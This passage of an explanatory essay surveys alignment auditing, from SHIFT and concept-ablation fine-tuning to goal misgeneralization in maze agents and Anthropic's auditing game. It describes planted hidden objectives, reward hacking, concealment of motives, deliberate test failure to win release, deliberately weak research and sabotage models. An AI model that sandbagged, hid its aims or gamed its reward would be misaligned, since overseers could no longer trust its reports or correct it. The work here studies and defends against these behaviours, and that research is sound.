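One classifier does the intended task and the other does a related one. The auditor must determine which would be more accurate on the full range of inputs, without labelled examples from outside the ambiguous set. The relaxed version lets the auditor see unlabelled inputs from outside that set, and the hard version does not.

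Marks chose classifiers because two of them can give exactly the same answers. Two chatbots will always differ somewhere, and researchers would then have to argue about whether an overseer could have noticed. Marks thinks the simplified problem keeps most of the technical difficulty of overseeing a model by its internal computation. The definition doesn't require text, and the two corgi classifiers described earlier satisfy it if the backgrounds in the data match the breeds perfectly.

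### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to solve an easy case of the hard version. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

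The classifier was a linear final step attached to Pythia-70M, a small language model. The method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Split the language model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, and estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's correct answers.
2. Have a person inspect each influential feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
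3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

For the first step, let *m* = −log *C*(*y*|*x*), where *C*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession *y* for biography *x*. A lower *m* is better. The contribution of a feature with activation *a* is the amount by which *m* rises when that activation becomes zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every feature, so the researchers estimated it from the slope of *m*:

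contribution ≈ −*a* × (∂*m*/∂*a*).

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features. Where this estimate was too rough, the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between *a* and zero.

They found 67 influential features. To interpret each one, they looked at the passages that activated it most in The Pile, a large general text collection, and at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. For example, one was active on female names, and another promoted words such as "himself" and "beard".

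| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
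| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "woman", so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender. The original classifier mostly predicted gender. SHIFT with retraining matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the method used no biographies of male nurses from the dataset and the person using it had seen none. The person's choice of features worked as well as using the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender, and it gave higher worst-group accuracy.

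The researchers also tried SHIFT with single neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Someone who had learned from MAIA or MILAN to label units one by one would have got stuck at step 2. The order of the steps carried over from image classifiers to this language model, but sparse autoencoder features had to replace the units.

Bias in Bios was an easier test than it looked. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted reaches 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group. That classifier read an earlier layer of the language model than SHIFT's did, and at SHIFT's layer the same deletion gave 86.5%. Much of SHIFT's effect came from features closely tied to individual words. Removing only the 10 features nearest the input gave 85.6%,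 compared with 88.5% for removing all 55.

Marks accepts the criticism in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), where he worries that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone shows a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds. He sees one advantage in SHIFT's ability to reveal a spurious correlation that nobody had noticed, whereas a person who deletes gendered words must already suspect gender. Images might provide a stricter test because a word list can't remove a beach from a photograph, and someone must suspect the background before cutting it out with software.

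Later versions of SHIFT need less human work. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeats the method on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with a language model judging the features. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025) turns the method into an automatic benchmark, adds Amazon product reviews, and drops the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. But because the benchmark starts from a known spurious feature, it measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates two concepts, not whether an auditor would have discovered the unwanted concept.

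The choice of features matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compares blocking artefact-related features in a clinical language model with blocking an equal number of mortality-related ones. Blocking the artefact features improved the model's predictions, while blocking the mortality features made them worse. MAIA's comparison with randomly chosen units also suggested that the choice matters.

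### Why a toy problem might be worth solving

Marks also argues that small tasks of this kind expose interpretability methods that only seem to work. His favourite example is saliency maps for image classifiers, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the network's output. The maps often look convincing, with the highlights falling on a bird's eye and beak. However, researchers later found that they looked just as convincing for an untrained network with random weights.

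An illusory explanation should fail when someone tries to use it. Marks therefore asks researchers to solve a problem, even an artificial one, that nobody else can solve under the same restrictions. He calls this a "fair fight". He admits that SHIFT would do worse than methods that could collect or generate new data. MAIA's audit had the same weakness.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The most direct evidence that work on spurious features carries over to misalignment is *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), which applies the same method to both. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. If developers fine-tune a chatbot on computer code with security holes, it may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The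 experiment was meant to produce a model that learned to write the insecure code without becoming harmful in general.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model in the usual way and looked for directions in its activations that represented unwanted concepts. They used sparse autoencoders and also principal component analysis, which found the directions along which the fine-tuned model differed most from the original. With both methods, they read the text that scored highest on each direction and judged whether the concept was unwanted. Some directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. The researchers used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's replies to generic prompts to find these directions.

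They then fine-tuned the original model again. This time they removed each unwanted direction *v*, scaled to length 1, from the activations *a* at every step:

*a* → *a* − (*v*·*a*)*v*.

The number *v*·*a* measures how far the activations point along *v*. During training, the model could neither use the removed direction nor receive weight updates through it. After training, the researchers ran the model with nothing removed.

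With principal components, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer insecure examples left a model more misaligned for the same amount of insecure code. Directions that the researchers chose by interpretation also worked better than random directions or the highest-ranked ones.

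The spurious-feature tasks were multiple-choice questions. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence, but in every training example that pronoun also matched the usual gender of the profession in the sentence. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The researchers tested the models on examples with the correlation reversed. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most of the topic pairs. Concept ablation improved accuracy, in some cases from near 0% to near 100%.

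In one failure, the researchers could not find separate features for subject-verb agreement and pronouns, two closely related grammar topics. Reading the directions took a lot of manual work, and automatic labels were not as good as human ones. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to work around the removed directions, or learn a different unwanted behavior that nobody thought to remove.

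The best tool also differed between the two problems, with principal components working better for emergent misalignment and sparse autoencoders working better for spurious features. An auditor who had practised only on the spurious-feature tasks would have used the weaker tool on the misaligned model.

It is also unclear why the method works. Suppose a model's activations are normally at −2 along a "misaligned" direction. Setting that value to 0 pushes the model towards misalignment during training. The model may then have no need to learn misalignment from the insecure code, so it behaves well when the push stops. After a reader of the post raised this possibility, the researchers separately tested changing the activations and blocking the weight updates. In one model, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it achieved nothing, and blocking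 the updates alone recovered most of the benefit. Keeping an unwanted concept out of what the model learned may therefore have contributed little to the method's success in the first model.

Other work on emergent misalignment gives further reasons for caution about concept ablation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the method has been tried on only two models and needs people to interpret features for each new one, whereas stopping fine-tuning early does not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. The resulting models behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled that instruction. The low misalignment reported for concept ablation was also measured on general questions, so it cannot rule out a similar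 trigger.

Emergent misalignment is not a hidden objective either, because the model gives harmful answers openly. The researchers chose it because they could easily measure whether the method had worked, though they expect adding examples of good behaviour to the training data would fix it more effectively.

### How much of this is about image models

Supporters of the structural argument say less about image models than about text models. Marks uses the X-ray classifier to illustrate the problem and lists the MAIA paper alongside SHIFT as an example of using interpretability to remove spurious cues. Techniques have also moved from images to text at least twice. *Sparse Feature Circuits* credits the inspiration for SHIFT to earlier work that interpreted and removed unwanted attention heads in CLIP, and the concept bottleneck in the table is adapted from a method for models that handle images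 and text.

The experiments were all on text. Marks proposes classifiers with spurious cues as a test for interpretability methods, whatever the type of input, and does not argue that images are the best place to practise. Hubinger moved the auditing game away from images because he expected language models to be closer to advanced AI than anything else available, and thought an AI auditor would find another language model easier to understand than an image model. None of these works measures whether a person or tool trained on image audits does better on a language model afterwards. The case for images is an inference from the shared structure, supported by the results on text.

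### Recognising the bad feature

SHIFT removed gender because a person could see at once that it has nothing to do with being a nurse. If an auditor has to recognise the bad feature, the method may fail on the models that matter most. Marks raised this objection in 2024. A classifier that should mark statements as true might instead learn to mark whatever intelligent people would believe. The auditor might then find a feature for "true according to smart humans" and have to distinguish it from a feature for "true" when both are active on nearly the same statements. Marks expected SHIFT to fail completely at this step.

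Recognising a feature is easier than predicting it. The person who judged the 67 features had to know the task, but didn't have to suspect beforehand that gender was involved. Audits of medical images, such as those by Pahde and colleagues, have worked the same way.

One reader questioned whether SHIFT had worked without revealing examples, since the researchers interpreted the features using The Pile, which presumably mentions many male nurses. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have shown that a feature responds to female pronouns. Those biographies could not strictly rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when the pronouns refer to nurses, but he thought such a feature too odd to take seriously. He conceded that ruling out such alternatives could become a serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour.

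Marks also proposed starting with cases in which a bad model must rely on something conspicuous. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond while its overseers watch through a camera. One classifier predicts whether the diamond is still in the vault, and another predicts whether it appears on the camera. The second always depends on information about the camera, so an auditor who finds that a classifier relies on camera features has good reason to suspect it. A model that behaves well only under observation would similarly rely on information about whether it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the giveaway was that the concept of biases in the grading system influenced the model's answers. Marks therefore suggests checking that a model's reasons are "not egregiously wrong", which is easier than confirming that they are right.

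He hopes to interpret less conspicuous features by their role in the network's computation as well as by the text that activates them. By 2024, nobody had shown that this would separate "true" from "true according to smart humans". Image audits could also offer some practice at hard judgements if researchers chose hard cases. For example, even a dermatologist may have to think about whether an unusual pattern in a skin photograph is an artefact or a sign of a rare condition.

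## The view that image audits miss the hard part

A sceptic can grant that some image audits take judgement and still doubt that they prepare anyone to find hidden objectives. Even a dermatologist puzzling over an odd mark in a skin photograph is asking about something in the picture. When a classifier relies on the background, one part of its input has a fixed link to its answer. An objective, by contrast, can produce opposite actions in different situations, and the action may depend on whether the model's inputs suggest that somebody is watching.

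### One objective, opposite answers

The corgi classifier's score is *w*<sub>c</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*s*. Moving the dog from snow to a beach changes *s* from −1 to +1, which raises the score by 2*w*<sub>s</sub> whichever dog is in the picture. An auditor who measures that change on a few pictures can predict it for all the others.

Now imagine a language model whose only objective is its own release to the public. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention a risk of this kind, in which a model does badly on a test on purpose because it reasons that a low score makes its release more likely. Suppose the model works out, before each answer,

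*G* = *P*(release | right answer) − *P*(release | wrong answer),

and answers correctly if *G* is positive and wrongly if *G* is negative. The probabilities are the model's own estimates, and the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | *P*(release), right answer | *P*(release), wrong answer | *G* | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of programming skill | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | Answers correctly |
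| Test of dangerous chemistry | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Answers wrongly |
| Same chemistry test, but the model thinks the testers can spot deliberate mistakes | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 | Answers correctly |
| Same chemistry question from a customer after release | 1 | 1 | 0 | Whatever ordinary training taught it |

No single number corresponds to 2*w*<sub>s</sub> here. Changing the topic from programming to chemistry makes the answer wrong in one case and leaves it right in another, depending on what the model believes about the testers. An auditor might notice that a chemistry feature is active before every wrong answer and delete that feature. The model would then be worse at chemistry but would still have its objective, and it might deliberately fail the next test if that test was about computer hacking.

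The features that explain the pattern better are the model's estimates of how companies decide on releases and what testers can detect. A harmless model trained on text about AI companies may have the same features. To tell the two models apart, the auditor has to find out how each one uses those estimates, which a description of what activates each feature doesn't show.

Strictly speaking, this is a difference of degree. Any network turns inputs into outputs, and image classifiers can combine features too, as some models in SAIA's tests did when they relied on two attributes. But two weights could completely describe the corgi classifier. No list of the release-seeking model's answers could be complete, while its objective fits in one sentence and covers situations nobody has listed. An auditor who doesn't know that objective has little basis for predicting what the model will do in a new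 situation.

The third and fourth rows also depend on whether the model can recognise a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines automated audits for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The audit transcripts were easy to tell from real use, with an average "realism win rate" of 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor had system prompts, tools and code from real use. The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so a recognisable test does not always distort the result. MAIA's generated pictures probably looked artificial too, but nothing in the dog classifier's training rewarded it for behaving differently on artificial pictures.

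### Game-playing agents that see pictures

Some networks that take pictures as input do have simple objectives. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward strengthens the ones that work. One agent played CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

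The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Formally, it occurs when an agent earns little reward there and, on average over its paths τ,

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>device</sub>(τ).

Here *p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) is the probability that a system pursuing some reward would take the path τ, averaged over many possible rewards. The other term is the probability that a system following a fixed rule, without pursuing anything, would take that path, averaged over many rules. So the definition compares how well these two explanations fit the same behaviour.

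The coin's usual position resembles a spurious feature, and Langosco and colleagues compare the agent's failure to that of classifiers that use unreliable features. The remedy is similar too, since placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But they add that in supervised learning (training on labelled examples, as with image classifiers), it is difficult to tell a wrong goal from a lost capability. The CoinRun agent is clearly still competent because it avoids obstacles on its way to the wrong place, whereas when a classifier calls a corgi a labrador, the auditor has only the wrong label to go on.

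The distinction matters because the usual remedies may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate, biased model of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world could make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. But *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that pursuing the wrong goal often looks like incompetence in real-world settings, and it called the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak at the time.

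Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these agents. In training, the cheese it had to find was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the point where the two routes split, predicted its choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent therefore seems to have had at least two goals, with the layout of the maze helping to determine which one it pursued.

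The researchers looked at the activations and found 11 channels out of 128, about halfway through the network, that tracked the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often sent the agent to a new location. However, moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. An auditor who labelled one channel "cheese" and deleted it would probably have left most of the goal in place.

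Reliance on a feature can also develop into something more like a preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object such as a red cross, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score and predicted that an agent would prefer A to B with probability

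σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted on three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining ones. Nothing in training had required consistent choices between objects. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward.

These experiments weaken the objection to using images. The agents studied by Mini and colleagues and by Brown and Young take pictures of mazes as input, and inspecting their channels, much as one would inspect those of an image classifier, revealed part of a goal. The objection applies better to classifiers, which label pictures and do not act. However, the maze agents have no concept of being tested, so auditors cannot use them to practise detecting an objective that depends on being observed.

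### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three levels of deception, adapting a scheme from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, because it can't stop looking like a stick. An opossum that plays dead shows conditioned deception, a fixed response to a threat. A poker player who bluffs shows complex deception, because she acts on a belief about what her opponent will think, and would act differently if that belief changed. The researchers compare the opossum to a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. An image classifier with a trojan would also show conditioned deception.

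The same behaviour can come from a reflex or a strategy. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that writes summaries of loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been planning to hide information, or it might have learned a reflex of writing critically about some nationalities. The researchers think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but would want further tests. For example, an auditor could change what the model believes about its reader and see whether the summaries change.

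This matters for testbeds because a detector that works reliably on one level may not work on another. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that a reflex and a strategy have much in common inside a model. They accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on complex ones, as has often happened in machine learning. But testing this would require examples of complex deception that researchers can label with confidence, and they argue that the field lacks them. Image classifiers cannot provide such examples because they have no beliefs about what others believe.

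### The debate about "numbers-go-up" science

Marks proposes judging audit methods on standard testbeds, which would make alignment auditing a "numbers-go-up" science, like the fields of machine learning in which everyone agrees on a metric to improve. His metric is the success rate of an AI auditor, and a good tool is one that raises it. Commenters on his post were discussing testbeds in general, not image classifiers, but some of their objections also apply to image audits.

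Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called the phrase an oxymoron. He thinks great science produces new concepts that cannot be scored against the old ones, and that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to specify beforehand what it should solve. He also thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that junior researchers should learn to understand misalignment instead of optimising someone else's proxy. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that he was proposing a specific metric and that Ngo needed to show what was wrong with it. He also repeated his point about solving problems that nobody else can, citing the atomic bomb of 1945.

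Another reader defended Marks by arguing that if alignment research is hard to verify, people outside a small group of experts have to take the experts' word for what works, and a trusted score would make them less dependent. Ngo's objection also applies to every benchmark, so it gives no reason to prefer one testbed to another. But it does describe a real danger for image audits, because a team could improve on MAIA's 83.7% by collecting balanced pictures and learn nothing about objectives.

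Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, mostly liked the proposal. His largest worry was that the testbeds would be unlike the kinds of misalignment that concern him most, so better scores on them would not be very useful. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so probing their behaviour works very well. He doesn't expect it to work on the systems he fears. He also pointed out that a tool might help an AI auditor only by making up for the auditor's weaknesses, while a human could get the same result with more effort.

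Marks replied that building good testbeds is indeed a huge pain. He estimated that the model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that he could now build a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. Those estimates address effort, but Greenblatt's main question was about resemblance. The post itself is closer to Greenblatt on that point, since its criterion is that testbeds should represent the misaligned models people might really encounter, especially those on which audits might fail. A dog classifier takes much less work to build than a language model with a planted objective, but it resembles those misaligned models less.

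Even language models with planted behaviours can differ from ordinary models in ways that matter for testing audits. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most such models had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Some also leaked their training material. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 outputs mentioned a fictional AI system or company from the training documents. Commenters thought "fried" was too strong. One argued that several of the changes were what you'd expect from a model trained to be poetic or flattering, but agreed that the leaks were a problem for stress-testing audits.

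Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, expects most audit methods to score close to 0% or close to 100% on any given testbed, with each method's score varying widely between testbeds. He therefore thinks the valuable work is to build a testbed on which existing methods fail and then find a method that succeeds on it. Raising an auditor's score from 50% to 60% matters much less to him. Marks agreed that the testbed is the hard part, but he took intermediate scores more seriously and said that AI auditors are needed to make the games repeatable. If Roger is right, a method's success on dog pictures is a poor guide even to its success on skin photographs, and a worse one to its success on language models.

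Another commenter said that even if an audit found the planted problem every time, they would hesitate to call a new model aligned after it passed. Dangerous patterns might be hidden in some form other than features, the commenter argued, and a system working against its auditors could exploit whatever they overlook. Marks did not reply directly, but he raises a similar worry in his post, writing that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from planted flaws, since researchers might develop techniques that work only on those.

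### How far an easy test should move belief

Bayes' rule can quantify how much evidence an easy test provides about whether a tool would work on the hard task. Let *a* be the probability that a tool passes the test if it would work on the hard task, and *b* the probability that it passes if it would not. A pass multiplies the odds that the tool works on the hard task by *a*/*b*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

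Suppose someone gives a tool a 20% chance of finding hidden objectives in a frontier model, which is odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers here are illustrative. The tool first takes an image audit that nearly every good tool would pass (*a* = 95%) but that many useless ones would pass too (*b* = 60%). If it passes, the odds become

(1/4) × (0.95/0.60) ≈ 0.40,

which is a probability of 28%. If it fails, they become (1/4) × (0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.03, or 3%. The table compares this with two other kinds of test.

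| Test | *a* | *b* | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and needs a skill that the hard task also needs | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Needs mostly different skills | 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
| Hard, and needs a skill that the hard task also needs | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

Failure is more informative in the first row and less informative in the other two. There is a simple rule behind this. Before the test, the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal the present belief. It follows that

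*P*(pass) × (rise after a pass) = *P*(failure) × (fall after a failure).

The less likely result therefore changes belief more. In the first row, the tool had a 67% chance of passing, so a pass raises belief by 8 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 17. In the third row, it had only a 14% chance, so a pass raises belief by 51 points and a failure lowers it by 8.

Anthropic has run a test that resembles the first row. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the company's audit methods on three language models that they had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. A miss would have been alarming. This result supports the researchers' conclusion that the audit would catch overt sabotage, but it is much weaker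 evidence that the audit would catch a model that hides its aims.

A failed audit is weak evidence against a method when a good method could easily have failed too. A method that reads a chatbot's unusual completions can't run on a dog classifier, and a method that labels units may fail because the image generator produced a poor picture of a corgi. Marks made a related complaint about some disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. He saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help in that setting, so he thought it a mistake to blame sparse autoencoders in particular.

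It also matters whether the belief is about one tool or a whole family of tools. White-box tools mostly failed to beat black-box ones in Sheshadri and colleagues' work, and one commenter took this as a real setback for using interpretability in audits. Another agreed, but thought the result should count mainly against the current tools, because researchers have explored little of what is possible. Even a promising family contains many tools that don't work, so one failure is not very surprising.

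Passing ten image audits can be little more informative than passing one, because the audits are far from independent. A tool that passes one because backgrounds are easy to recognise will probably pass the other nine for the same reason, and belief should then stay close to 28%. If the audits were ten independent tests of the first kind, passing them all would raise belief from 20% to about 96%.

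Numbers can also illustrate the commenter's worry about a perfect score. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and the audit scores 100% on the testbeds, finding every planted flaw and never raising a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to zero if the audit also finds every real hidden objective, but only to about 5% if it finds half of them, and to about 9% if it finds one in ten.

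## The view that objectives should be planted in language models instead

A perfect score on a testbed is useful evidence about a new model only to the extent that the planted flaws resemble the ones developers fear. Some researchers therefore want auditors to practise on known flaws, as image auditors do, but want those flaws to be objectives planted in a large language model. The best-known attempt is the auditing game Anthropic described in March 2025, which used the model that put chocolate in recipes.

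### How Anthropic planted the objective

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second AI trained to imitate human judgement. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a chatbot that has learned about them can earn high scores for bad answers. Anthropic set out to build a chatbot whose objective was to exploit such errors.

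The researchers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give any recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate, and another was that they give health advice a lower score if it tells people to see a doctor. The researchers taught these errors to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by generating many fictional blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented the errors as real and training the model on them. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who played in the game, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the training text also included fake news stories about a paper from Oxford.

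The model had learned about the errors, but it took a second phase of training to make it exploit them. That phase rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52 errors and left out the other five.

Those five errors let the researchers check whether the model had learned an objective or just 47 separate habits. The only connection between chocolate in an omelette and bad medical advice is the claim that reward models score both highly. There is no reason to expect a model with 47 separate habits to exploit the held-out errors, but this one did. Like photographs of corgis in the snow, the five errors are the only cases where the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

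A further check used errors that the model had never come across. The researchers put a news article in the prompt that revealed some new preference, and varied whose preference it was. Let *p*<sub>RM</sub> be the share of answers that follow the preference when it belongs to reward models, and *p*<sub>other</sub> the share when it belongs to somebody else, such as a mathematician. Over the course of training, the difference

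*p*<sub>RM</sub> − *p*<sub>other</sub>

grew by 11 percentage points. Taking the difference removes any general tendency to copy what is in the prompt. Bricken gives a more colourful example, which an AI auditor thought of by itself. If someone tells the model that Stanford researchers have found that AIs love giving financial advice, and then asks about volcanoes, it starts giving financial advice.

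At first the model readily disclosed its objective of getting a high score, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore also trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such disclosures, so that concealment also became a way to get a high score.

### Four teams look for it

The people who trained the model told four teams of auditors nothing about it. Each team first investigated the model freely. The organisers then gave the team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other bad behaviours the model showed from the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors. Bricken recalls that the teams had three days.

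Anthropic gave the teams different levels of access.

| Team | Model weights | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

Some of the auditors' tactics were very simple. They chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started an answer for it, written as a private note about what it should remember not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models.

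The breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. Once a team found those documents, it could read the list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it had learned about errors in reward models. On the fastest team, one researcher found them in 90 minutes.

Team 3 won without sparse autoencoders, so they were not necessary. Team 4 had neither the weights nor the data, so the reason it lost is less clear. Anthropic thinks access to the data was crucial, but advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. One reader, who had applied to join team 4, doubted that its members were as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules. A more skilled team might have done better with the same access.

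### What the autoencoders added to a text search

The fastest team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which sparse-autoencoder features activated. They then read the training passages that activated each of these features most. One feature activated most on passages about errors in reward models, which led the team to the documents.

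The researchers were astonished at first because they seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. Then they tried the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The search found the documents just as well without using the model, because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems that misbehave.

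The search fails if the auditor starts from the symptom instead, because a search for a chocolate omelette recipe turns up other recipes. But while the model writes that recipe, features for reward-model errors are active alongside the features for cooking. Anthropic switched these features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. So an auditor who already suspected some kind of AI misbehaviour could find the documents quickly by searching, and an auditor with the autoencoder could trace a strange recipe to its cause and test the connection.

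The steps are close to those of an image audit, but the important feature was unrelated to anything in the recipe. Someone who had practised only on dog pictures would know the steps, but might look for something in the input and dismiss a feature about reward models as noise. Anthropic said its results did not yet show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

### Auditors that can play again

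A human team can play a game like this only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Skilled auditors are also scarce, and their abilities vary. Even if the four teams had been interchangeable, their three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). With 42 wins in 100 independent attempts, the uncertainty would be only about 10 percentage points either way.

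Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agent that played the auditing game could chat with the model, run semantic searches of its training data and use interpretability tools, for example to list the hundred most active features on any prompt. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and semantic search were key to finding the objective.

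The researchers also built an agent that writes tests for a specified behaviour. Its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick out the real problems. One reader noticed that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, which were doing research badly on purpose and hard-coding answers to test cases.

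Marks bases his proposed metric on this work because researchers can add or remove the agent's tools one at a time. One of his examples is a tool that compares a model with an earlier version of itself. He would give the tool to an agent and see whether the agent more often discovers that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned. Researchers would normally just check whether the differences the tool reports look right.

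The 13% and 42% may be too high. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game that it used for the final test because it had only one good game for open-ended investigations, a shortage that AuditBench has since eased. Marks also notes that most of the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, and a researcher who knows the answer may unintentionally give it away in the agent's instructions. MAIA's prompt gave away a good deal in the same way by suggesting tests of "background features". Agents also have weaknesses that people don't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person as much.

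### The cost, and an open copy

Marks estimated that the original model took 8 to 12 months of work. About 30% of that went into developing the method of training on fictional documents and testing that it worked. Nobody has to repeat that part for a new model.

Outside researchers could not use the original model, because Anthropic had not released it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it that December from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and released the result along with its training data. ("Model organism" is the field's name for a model with a planted flaw, by analogy with the fruit flies of biology.)

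They used the same fictional documents but simplified the second phase. For each prompt they generated six answers, four of them with instructions to plan how to exploit the errors. Every answer got the score

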